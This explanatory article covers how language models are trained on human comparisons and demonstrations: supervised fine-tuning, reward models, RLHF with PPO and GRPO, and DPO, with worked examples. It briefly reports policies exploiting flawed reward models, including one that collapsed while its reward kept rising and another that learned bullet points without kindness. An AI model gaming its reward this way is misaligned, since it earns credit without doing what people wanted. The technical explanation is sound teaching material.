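# Learning human values from comparisons and demonstrations in language models, with and without a reward model

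## What does it mean to learn values from comparisons or demonstrations?

Training a language model on human preferences means adjusting it to give the kind of answer that people would choose. A language model predicts text by assigning a probability to every possible next piece, given the text so far. Prediction alone does not make a good assistant, so developers train the model further on two kinds of evidence about what people want. A demonstration is an example response that someone wrote or picked out for the model to imitate. A comparison records which of two responses to the same prompt someone preferred. With either kind of evidence, developers can fit a separate reward model, which gives each response a score, and then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. They can also train the language model directly on the evidence, without a reward model.

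*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) illustrates demonstrations and comparisons with a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The demonstration is a good answer, which advises the student to acknowledge the delay politely, give a reason and offer a new deadline, and includes a draft to copy. The comparison pairs that answer with a worse one, which advises the student to say they were busy and let the professor deal with it.

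### Why the goal comes from data

A language model spends most of its training predicting the next word of text from the internet. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, point out that this is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Better prediction does not remove this difference. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model must learn about the misconception to predict human text well, but an assistant should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

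A better objective can be hard to write down. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, needs a reward function, which turns each outcome into a number for the system to maximise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) considers a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward function would have to take the robot's sensor readings and return a high number when the egg is properly scrambled and a low one otherwise, and it is not clear how anyone would write it. Simple substitutes often give the robot a high score even when its owner is dissatisfied with the result.

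A programmed reward is also a poor proxy for the real goal in language tasks such as translation and summarisation. Researchers had long trained systems for these tasks against automatic scores such as BLEU and ROUGE, which measure overlap with a human-written reference, but a summary can overlap heavily with its reference and still get the main fact wrong. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) turned to learned rewards for tasks like these.

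"Be helpful and honest" is even harder to write as a formula. Ouyang and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI wanted their models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but they had trouble measuring honesty and harm. Measuring honesty would require comparing a model's output with its belief, which they had no way to read, so they checked whether its statements were true. For harm, they first asked their labellers (the contractors who wrote and judged responses) to flag anything potentially harmful, then dropped the question because it required too much guessing about how someone would use the text. The aims can also conflict, for instance when a user asks for something dangerous. The team prioritised helpfulness during training, and truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

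People find it easier to judge an answer than to specify what they want from one. Xiao and Zhu (2025), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, observe that it can be hard to describe what people want until they see a response. Comparisons suit this situation because a person can recognise good behaviour without being able to produce it. Christiano and colleagues gave the example of robots with many joints and very non-human bodies, which no one can easily steer by hand. They also found that people are more consistent when making comparisons than when assigning absolute scores, and Ziegler and colleagues had the same experience with text.

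"Value" here has the narrow meaning of a reward, a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Researchers choose the function so that its numbers account for the choices people made. Christiano and colleagues treat the reward as a hidden factor that explains a person's judgements, and Zeng and colleagues describe the task as finding a reward that "rationalizes the data". People need not have such a number in their heads or endorse it on reflection. The reward also depends on whose choices were used. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, and they state that their procedure fits the model to the preferences expressed by a specific group, mostly those labellers and the researchers themselves, and not to broader "human values". When members of the group disagree, a single reward has to represent all of them.

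### From predicted words to a policy

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. To find the probability of a whole response, one multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the prompt and the tokens before it. With x for the prompt and y₁ to yₙ for the tokens of the response:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

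Suppose the prompt asks whether a shop is open at the weekend and the response is "Closed Sundays". If the model gives "Closed" a probability of 0.5, then "Sundays" 0.4, then the marker that ends the response 0.9, the whole response has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. Any model that builds up a probability element by element this way is a sequence model, and language models are the main example. The product shrinks quickly with length, so a response of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a probability of about 4 in 10²⁰. Researchers therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum (the natural logarithm of 0.18 is about −1.71), and they look mostly at how a probability changes during training, since its absolute size means little.

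In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is a rule for choosing actions. Here the policy is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. If the question about the shop had only two possible replies, one polite and one curt, a policy might give each a probability of 0.5. Training shifts probability from one reply to the other.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest way to shift it. Developers collect prompts, obtain a demonstration for each, and join each pair into one sequence. They run the model over the sequence and record the probability it gives to each token of the demonstration. The loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, is minus the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities. It excludes the prompt's tokens. In an example from Xiao and Zhu, the prompt asks for the square of 2 and the loss covers only the words "The result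 is 4." In a longer conversation, the same masking excludes everything the user wrote, so one pass over the text trains the model on all of the assistant's replies. If the demonstration is "Closed Sundays" and the model initially gives it a probability of 0.18, the loss starts at 1.71. It falls to 0.51 once training has raised that probability to 0.6.

Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, going through the data 16 times. The model was already overfitting after the first pass, as measured by its loss on demonstrations it had not seen, but further passes still improved its ratings from both people and a reward model. Although the two skills are related, a model can evidently get worse at predicting a labeller's exact words while getting better at writing what a labeller likes, which is one limit of pure imitation.

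Developers who go on to train with comparisons usually keep a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model, called the reference policy. The new policy should not drift too far from it. If the reference policy assigns a probability of 0.5 each to the polite and the curt reply, those probabilities stay fixed however much the new policy changes.

To measure the drift, researchers use the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). One takes the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference policy's probability for each response, then averages these logarithms, weighting each response by the policy's own probability:

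KL(policy ‖ reference) = Σ policy(y) × ln [policy(y) / reference(y)]

Suppose training moves the policy to 0.9 for the polite reply and 0.1 for the curt one. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). An unchanged policy has a divergence of zero, and one that always gives the polite reply has a divergence of 0.69. The order of the two distributions matters, and putting the reference policy first in this example gives 0.51. Zeng and colleagues show that SFT amounts to minimising a KL divergence with the demonstrators' distribution first and the model's second. Real prompts have too many possible responses to sum over, so developers sample responses from the policy and average the log ratios.

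Preference training commonly aims to maximize reward minus beta times the KL divergence from the reference policy. The developer sets beta, and a smaller value lets the policy move further from the reference. Suppose the reference policy gives a polite reply and a curt one equal probability, and the polite reply's reward is higher by 1. Raising the polite reply's probability to 0.9 increases the average reward by 0.4 and adds a penalty of 0.37 times beta. The net gain is about 0.03 when beta is 1 and 0.36 when beta is 0.1. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty partly because a reward model is trustworthy only near the kind of text that people judged. Their labellers also judged only style, so the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

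### The Bradley–Terry model

A reward is a number and a comparison is a choice, so something has to connect them. Nearly everyone in this field uses the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring response A to response B depend on the gap between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

With no gap, the formula gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred. With a gap of 1, it gives the better response a 73% chance, and with a gap of 2, an 88% chance. Each additional unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the probability that one beats the other.

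Zeng and colleagues show how the formula also follows from a model of how a person chooses. The person perceives each response's reward plus some random noise and picks the response with the larger total. If the noise terms are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the result is exactly the logistic formula above. The model therefore predicts many "mistakes" when the two rewards are close and almost none when they are far apart. But human labellers sometimes misread or click the wrong button even when the rewards are far apart, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers were random. With this correction, the predicted chance of choosing the higher-reward response falls from 88% to 84% for a reward gap of 2, and it never exceeds 95%, however wide the gap.

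The model restricts what preferences can look like. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the two gaps add up, so the model requires them to prefer A to C 88% of the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference learning, lists the ways in which human choices break this rule, including cycles (A over B, B over C, C over A) and labellers with different tastes.

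The formula uses only differences in reward, so comparisons can reveal only differences. Adding 100 to the reward of both A and B leaves every prediction the same. More generally, Rafailov and colleagues state that two reward functions produce identical preferences if they differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt. A reward of 7 for a poem and 3 for a bug fix therefore doesn't show that the poem was the better piece of work, since the two responses answer different prompts and no comparison linked them. Developers pick the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted their rewards so that the labellers' demonstrations had an average reward of zero.

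Raheja and Pochhi call the reward "scale-free" for this reason, which is imprecise. The zero point is arbitrary, but the scale is not, because doubling every reward would change a predicted 73% to 88%. The data record which response won but not by how much, so a large gap in reward means that people reliably choose A, not necessarily that A is much better. A trivial advantage that everyone notices, such as having no typos, can produce a larger gap than a serious one that half of the labellers overlook.

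### Four combinations, and how they arrived

The kind of evidence and the use of a separate reward model are independent choices, which gives four combinations.

| | With a separate reward model | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Two-stage reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | Direct preference optimisation (DPO) |
| Demonstrations | Inverse reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) |

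Two-stage RLHF fits a reward model to comparisons and then optimises the policy against it. DPO puts the policy's log-probability ratios into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains on the comparisons in one step. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the demonstrated choices would have been likely, and a policy can then train on that reward. The table classifies training steps, and a finished assistant has usually been through more than one. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, used SFT and then two-stage RLHF.

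Bradley and Terry published their statistical model of comparisons in 1952, and several groups had trained small systems on human ratings or rankings before 2017. That year, Christiano and colleagues scaled the idea up to deep neural networks in simulated control tasks. People watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one. With about 700 of these labels, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning with the true reward on eight simulated robotics tasks. With 900, it taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which no one had a reward function. The backflip labels took less than an hour of human time. Ziegler and colleagues brought the method to language models in 2019, using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. For style, they used 5,000 judgements, each a choice of the best of four continuations, and people preferred the tuned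 model's text to the original's 86% of the time. For summarisation, they used 60,000 judgements, and the resulting models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, perhaps because some labellers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. Ouyang and colleagues moved on to general instructions in 2022, and their labellers preferred the outputs of a tuned 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. A year later, Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO and tested it on models of up to 6 billion parameters. They reported results at least as good as those of existing methods, including two-stage RLHF, on controlling sentiment, summarisation and dialogue.

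## How is a reward model learned and used?

Zeng and colleagues still described two-stage RLHF as the standard pipeline in 2026. The pipeline usually starts with a model that developers have already fine-tuned on demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 this way and reported each step in detail.

### From rankings to a score

Labellers on the GPT-3 project saw between four and nine responses to a prompt and ranked them. Ranking four responses gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so this method collects comparisons much faster than showing two responses at a time. Most of the responses came from models trained only on demonstrations, and some came from models that had already been trained with reinforcement learning.

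The reward model is a modified language model. A language model's last layer produces one number for every token in its vocabulary, and these numbers determine the probabilities of the next token. Developers replace that layer with one that produces a single number, the reward. The new model takes the prompt and response together as input and scores the whole response, using what the original model learned about language.

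Training adjusts the model so that the preferred response in each pair scores higher. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model assigns to the labeller's choice:

loss = −ln [1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))))]

Suppose the reward model gives 1.5 to a polite reply and 0.5 to a curt one, and the labeller preferred the polite reply. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability of the labeller's choice is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the labeller had preferred the curt reply, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. The strength of the correction to the two scores is 1 minus this probability, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore hardly change it.

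Pairs from the same ranking are not independent, since each response in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. They then processed all the pairs from a ranking together, averaging their losses, and accuracy on new data improved. They still stopped after one pass, which became common practice. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that a second pass can help, since eight of their eighteen best reward models had gone through the data twice.

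Developers check a reward model by counting how often it gives the preferred response the higher score in pairs not used in training. Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether their reward models could predict the preferences of new labellers. They split their labellers into five groups, trained on data from four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% for the held-out group and 72.4% for labellers in the training groups. Two labellers agreed about 73% of the time, so the reward model predicted a labeller's choice roughly as well as another labeller's choice did.

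The project used about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations, 33,000 with rankings, and 31,000 without labels for reinforcement learning. A single reward model with 6 billion parameters scored the outputs of policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, so the largest policy was 29 times the size of the reward model. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower loss, but its training was less stable and using it would have greatly increased the compute needed for reinforcement learning.

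### Selecting responses or training the policy

The simplest use of the score is best-of-n. The policy writes n responses, the reward model scores each one, and the system returns the one with the highest score. If three drafts score 0.2, 1.4 and 0.9, the user sees the second. The policy does not change, so it has to write n responses to every question.

Reinforcement learning pays that cost during training instead. The developer maximises the average reward minus beta times the KL divergence, which for a single sampled response comes to

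r(x, y) − beta × ln [policy(y | x) / reference(y | x)]

Ouyang and colleagues set beta to 0.02. If a response is 20 times as likely under the policy as under the reference policy, the logarithm is 3.0 and the penalty is 0.06. Direct methods use an exact formula for the policy that maximises this objective. The formula involves a sum over all possible responses, so two-stage RLHF approaches the best policy in small steps instead.

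The classic algorithm for this is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which repeats the following cycle:

1. The policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch (512 prompts in the GPT-3 project).
2. The reward model scores each response, and the training program subtracts the KL penalty.
3. A value network, which is another large model, estimates at each token how much reward the response will earn. The advantage measures how much better or worse things turned out than that estimate.
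4. An update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.
5. The program discards the batch and samples new responses from the updated policy.

PPO limits the size of each update by clipping, which stops rewarding changes in a token's probability beyond a set ratio to its value when the response was generated. Ouyang and colleagues set the limit at 20%. If a good token had a probability of 0.10, PPO therefore gives no further reward for raising it above 0.12 in that round. The KL penalty separately limits the policy's total drift from the reference policy.

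The team trained each policy on 256,000 sampled responses. Their labellers preferred the resulting 175-billion-parameter model to the original GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. Training lowered scores on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation, but the team largely reversed this by mixing updates on pretraining text into PPO.

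The value network in PPO takes a lot of compute. It is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that it is also hard to train, because usually only the last token of a response receives a reward. The network therefore has to learn to evaluate partial responses from a score given at the end.

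Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does not use a value network. The policy generates a group of responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. For rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0, the average is 1, the standard deviation is 0.71, and the advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Every token in a response gets the same advantage. GRPO keeps the clipping and usually applies the KL penalty in the loss instead of the reward, as Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. Lambert adds that GRPO often needs many more samples per prompt than PPO, since it compares each response only with the others in its group.

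GRPO compares responses within a group, which suits the way reward models learn. *Multi-hop Reasoning via Early Knowledge Alignment* (2025) points out that reward models' training data also rank responses to the same question, and scores for different prompts have no common zero point. But GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which discards the size of the differences. Rewards of 1.01, 1, 1 and 0.99 give the same advantages as 2, 1, 1 and 0, so GRPO can update the model as strongly for a trivial difference as for a large one.

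### Written judgements, rubrics and AI labels

A scalar reward model outputs a score without reasons. A generative reward model keeps the language model's ordinary output layer and writes its judgement as text. Given a prompt and two responses, it may write only "A" or "B", or it may reason about the responses first. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained both answer-only and reasoning judges on pairs of short stories. They used SFT on the correct verdicts for the answer-only judges and GRPO for the reasoning judges, rewarding correct verdicts regardless of the reasoning.

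They then used the judges to train policies. The policy wrote two stories for each prompt, and the judge compared them twice with the order swapped, since a judge may favour whichever story comes first. If the two verdicts cancelled out, the program dropped the pair. They trained the policy on the remaining pairs with the DPO loss, and it then wrote new stories for the next round. This setup, called online DPO, has a separate reward model but no numerical reward.

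Developers can also give a judge a rubric, a written list of what to look for. For the email to a professor, the criteria might be that the reply acknowledges the delay, gives a reason and proposes a new deadline. Malik and colleagues used rubrics with OpenAI's GPT-4o to decide whether responses to risky requests had correctly complied or refused. A rubric makes the standard visible and easy to change, but someone has to choose the criteria, and a judge can still misapply them.

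A language model can also do the labeller's work, which makes labels much cheaper. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested how useful such labels are in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They gathered 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources, many already labelled by language models. Human annotators verified a small set, and language models then labelled more pairs, with similar human-verified pairs in their prompts as examples. After each of eight rounds, the researchers looked for new pairs similar to those the reward model had got wrong. Finally, they extended the filtering to the remaining pairs without human annotators, keeping 26 million pairs in total.

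In an early version of the project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the starting model. Later, 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters, on average across six benchmarks.

Filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which may be noise, while human curation raised it by 2.3. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points, while those who also had written guidelines, search engines and AI assistants raised it by 3.2. Most of the benefit therefore came from careful checking, aided by AI tools, rather than from human labeling alone. Liu and colleagues suggest that their AI judges may have been too weak, so better models could narrow the gap.

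Like the reward models of 2022, the finished Skywork models output a scalar and are trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. The 8-billion-parameter version still scored 84.1 on RewardBench 2, while LMUnit, a 72-billion-parameter judge that works from written criteria, scored 82.1. Good data can evidently make up for an older design and a smaller model, at least on benchmarks.

### Does benchmark accuracy predict a better policy?

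Training a policy takes a lot of compute, so developers would like to choose a reward model with a test that takes little. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, most with four responses, only one of them correct, so guessing scores 25%. It covers factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic. Another set of questions, such as "Name a colour of the rainbow", has several equally good answers, which a reward model should score about the same.

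The benchmark predicted best-of-n results well. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses from the same 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3. A reward model's benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the responses it chose on tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following.

A reward model's benchmark score was much less predictive of results with PPO. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the Tulu model with 17 different reward models. Reward models with benchmark scores from 50 to 69 produced policies of about the same quality, close to that of a DPO model trained on the same preference data. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly helped because they were trained from a different base model than the policy. Results were also worse when the reward model's training prompts differed from the prompts used in PPO. The researchers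 therefore advise developers to train a reward model from their own base model, using the recipe of a high-scoring one.

The good result for best-of-n may not hold for every kind of preference. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares three benchmarks of how well reward models fit individual users. The best benchmark had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

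Two generative reward models with nearly equal accuracy can have opposite effects on the policies they train. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose scores on three benchmarks differed by less than one point. A policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B collapsed even as its reward kept rising. The two reward models differed in how they explained their verdicts. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had reasons that did not match the reference explanation, against 40% for Qwen3-14B. In one example of a correct verdict with a bad reason, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and the reward model picks the kinder reply because it has bullet points. A policy trained on such verdicts can learn to use bullet points without learning to be kind.

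This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Another AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, both wrote the reference explanations and decided which reasons matched them. Qwen3-14B is also from the same model family as the policy, which mattered in the study by Malik and colleagues and might partly explain its success here.

Raychev and colleagues found that a more accurate judge can train a lower-rated policy. Their reasoning judges were more accurate than the answer-only judges at every size, but the answer-only judges produced the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. Within one training run, a reasoning judge at 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version at 82.3%. However, the ratings came from a larger answer-only judge, whose preferences may resemble those of the smaller ones. When a different AI judge compared 80 pairs of stories,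 it picked the answer-only side 42 times, or about half the time. The study therefore doesn't show that people would prefer the answer-only policies.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why accuracy is too crude a measure of a reward model. In the paper's simplest setting, the upward push on a response equals its probability times the gap between its reward and the policy's average reward. Suppose a policy writes a bad answer 50% of the time (reward 0), a mediocre one 45% of the time (reward 0.6) and an excellent one 5% of the time (reward 1). The average reward is 0.32. The push is 0.45 × 0.28 = 0.13 for the mediocre answer and 0.05 × 0.68 = 0.03 for the excellent one, so training at first favours the mediocre answer.

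Now suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer a 0. The average falls to 0.05, the push on the mediocre answer turns slightly negative, and the excellent answer rises fastest. A mistake about a response that the policy almost never writes would barely matter. A reward model's usefulness therefore depends partly on the policy it will train, but ranking accuracy counts all such errors equally. Shang and colleagues built versions of the measure that weight errors by the harm they do to a given policy. These usually predicted the results of RLHF better than plain accuracy did, although the correlation was still weak in some cases.

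## How can a model learn from comparisons without a reward model?

Two-stage RLHF fits a reward model and then needs many rounds of sampling to find a policy that scores well. Rafailov and colleagues avoided that search with DPO, which starts from an exact formula for the policy that best balances a given reward against KL divergence. Solving the formula for the reward expresses it in terms of the policy, so developers can fit the policy to the comparisons as if it were the reward model.

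### The best policy for a given reward

The objective is the same as in two-stage RLHF: average reward minus beta times the KL divergence from the reference policy. The policy that maximises it is

best policy(y | x) = reference(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / beta) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. It then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all responses to the prompt, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

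Suppose the reference policy gives replies A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With beta at 1, the factors are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, and the products add up to 2.15. Dividing by 2.15 gives probabilities of about 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. With beta at 0.5, reply C gains more, and the probabilities are 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66.

We can check the result for a beta of 1 by comparing it with two simpler policies. Leaving the reference policy unchanged gives an average reward of 0.5 with no penalty. Always giving reply C has a reward of 2 and a penalty of 2.30, for a total of −0.30. The reweighted policy's total is 0.77, which is higher than both.

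No other policy can beat that score, because the objective for any policy equals

beta × ln Z(x) − beta × KL(policy ‖ best policy)

The policy doesn't affect the first term, which is 0.77 in the example. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the maximum is at the best policy.

Researchers knew this formula before DPO, but it was hard to use because Z(x) sums over every possible response. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ responses of just ten tokens.

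### From the formula to a loss

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = beta × ln [best policy(y | x) / reference(y | x)] + beta × ln Z(x)

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. In the example with beta at 1, the implicit rewards of A, B and C are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23. Each is 0.77 below the true reward, so the gaps between them are still 1.

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the two responses' rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so their rewards contain the same beta × ln Z(x) term, which cancels. The chance that people prefer one response to the other therefore depends only on the two implicit rewards, which we can compute from the policy and the reference policy.

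DPO puts the policy being trained in place of the unknown best policy and maximises the probability of the labellers' choices:

loss = −ln [1 / (1 + exp(−margin))]

margin = beta × ln [policy(preferred | x) / reference(preferred | x)] − beta × ln [policy(rejected | x) / reference(rejected | x)]

This is the usual loss for a reward model, with the implicit reward in place of the score.

For example, suppose the reference policy gives the preferred response a log-probability of −20 and the rejected one −22. Training starts from the reference policy, so the margin is initially zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then raises the preferred response's log-probability to −18 and lowers the rejected one's to −25. The log ratios are now 2 and −3, which differ by 5. With beta at 0.1, the margin is 0.5, the predicted chance of the labeller's choice is 62%, and the loss is 0.47.

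Using the implicit reward doesn't restrict which preferences the method can represent. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the predicted comparisons nor the best policy. Rafailov and colleagues proved that such additions can turn any reward into exactly one implicit reward, provided the reference policy gives every response a probability above zero. The same cancellation works for rankings of more than two responses.

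A DPO training step needs only the policy and the reference policy. The program computes the log-probabilities of both responses under each model, calculates the loss and updates the policy. It does not sample text or use a value network. In *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF, Lambert adds that developers can compute the reference policy's log-probabilities once and store them, which roughly halves peak memory use.

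### What each update does

The gradient of a quantity, written ∇, is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to raise that quantity fastest. For one comparison, DPO moves the parameters in the direction

beta × w × [∇ ln policy(preferred | x) − ∇ ln policy(rejected | x)]

The term in brackets raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. As in reward-model training, the weight w is the predicted probability of the wrong verdict, here 1 / (1 + exp(margin)). It starts at 0.5 for every pair and has fallen to 0.38 in the example above. A badly ordered pair with a margin of −2 gets about seven times the weight of a well-ordered pair with a margin of 2.

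Rafailov and colleagues also tried unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of preferred responses and lowers that of rejected ones without this weight. On summarisation, the resulting model wrote a few words and then repeated "when" over and over. A log-probability has no lower limit, so an unweighted method can keep lowering it for rejected responses long after the model has learned to avoid them, and damage the rest of the model's writing. DPO's weight shrinks as the margin grows, so it lowers the log-probability of rejected responses less strongly.

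A pair counts as well ordered if the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's is higher under the policy than under the reference policy, even if the rejected response is still more likely. Suppose the log-probabilities start at −30 for the preferred response and −20 for the rejected one, and training moves them to −27 and −22. The margin is again 0.5 and the loss 0.47, but the policy is still about 150 times as likely to write the rejected response. The preferred response can even become less likely during training, as long as the rejected one's log-probability falls further.

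### What the derivation assumes

DPO reaches the best policy for the true reward only if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. If labellers prefer B to A 73% of the time, a reward margin of 1 fits their choices, and the average gradient from that pair is zero. But if they prefer B every time, no finite margin fits, so the loss keeps falling as the margin widens. The policy can then drift further and further from the reference policy, whatever the value of beta.

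The derivation also assumes the policy can take any distribution over responses. In a real network, all responses share the same parameters, so changing the probability of one changes the probabilities of others. The proof shows that some policy has the right implicit reward, but not that a given network can represent that policy or that training will produce it.

Finally, the comparisons have to cover the responses that matter. Suppose the data for the three replies above compare only A and B. With beta at 1, a perfect fit makes B 1.36 times as likely as A, but it doesn't determine the probability of C. A policy that gives C 1% and one that gives it 90% can have the same loss. In two-stage RLHF, the policy would sample C and the reward model would score it, perhaps wrongly, while the KL penalty would discourage the policy from changing much. DPO applies the penalty only through the responses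 in its dataset. Lambert names dataset coverage as a limit on direct methods.

Rafailov and colleagues recommend collecting comparisons between responses sampled from the reference policy. When they had to use responses from an unknown model, they first fine-tuned their own model on the preferred responses and used the result as the reference policy. This brought the reference policy closer to the data.

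### The first experiments

In a May 2023 experiment, Rafailov and colleagues trained models to continue the opening of a film review in a positive tone. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large on film reviews and used it to generate four continuations for each of 25,000 openings. A sentiment classifier ranked the continuations, which gave six comparisons per opening. Because the classifier defined the true reward, the team could measure exactly how much reward each policy earned and how far it had moved from the reference policy.

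Across 22 training runs with different methods and settings, DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence. It also beat a version of PPO that trained on the classifier's own scores. That version had no reward model errors, so its lower reward must have come from the optimisation. DPO did well even though the classifier's preference labels were perfectly consistent, while the Bradley–Terry model assumes noisy choices.

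The summarisation test used Reddit posts, existing human comparisons of summaries, and GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 compared each method's summaries with ones written by people. It rated DPO's summaries better about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%, each at its best sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is). PPO got much worse at high temperatures, sometimes falling to the level of the original GPT-J, while DPO was more stable. Further SFT on the preferred summaries alone did not significantly improve results.

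Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. In the same comparison, GPT-4 chose DPO 47% of the time when the prompt asked only which summary covered the important points better, and 54% when the prompt also asked it to consider concision. The researchers used the concision prompt for their main results because it matched human judgement more closely. GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, but DPO's lead of four points above 50% is small, given that changing the prompt can reverse the winner.

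When the Reddit-trained models summarized news articles, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's beat them 26% of the time, although PPO had trained on extra unlabelled Reddit posts.

For dialogue, the team used 170,000 conversations from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic and a 2.8-billion-parameter model called Pythia. Among the methods that needed little enough computation to be practical, only DPO produced answers that GPT-4 preferred to the dataset's preferred responses. It performed about as well as best-of-128, or better. The team also tried a publicly available PPO model but found no setting in which it beat the original Pythia, so they used best-of-128 as a rough stand-in for PPO. Only the sentiment and summarisation tests therefore compared DPO with a working version of PPO.

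### From Zephyr to current models

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes other methods from the same period that also trained on rankings without reinforcement learning, but with different losses. DPO became the best known, though not immediately. Lambert recalls that many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF when DPO appeared, and that finding the right data and settings took until the autumn of 2023. He credits two models, Zephyr and Tulu 2, with making DPO popular, and he worked on both.

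In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) wanted to train a small chat model without human labels. DPO suited them because it needed no sampling during training, and each run typically took two to four hours on 16 GPUs. They first fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on about 200,000 conversations generated by GPT-3.5. The comparisons came from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 had rated four models' responses to each of 64,000 prompts. For each prompt, the team treated the highest-rated response as preferred and a random one of the other three as rejected, which gave more varied and more difficult pairs than always rejecting the worst.

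Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation judged by GPT-4. Llama 2 Chat, a model ten times its size that Meta trained with two-stage RLHF, scored 6.86. But GPT-4 had also labelled Zephyr's training data, and Tunstall and colleagues note that GPT-4 tends to give higher scores to models trained on its own output. Zephyr was also much worse at mathematics and coding than the leading commercial models, and it was not trained for safety.

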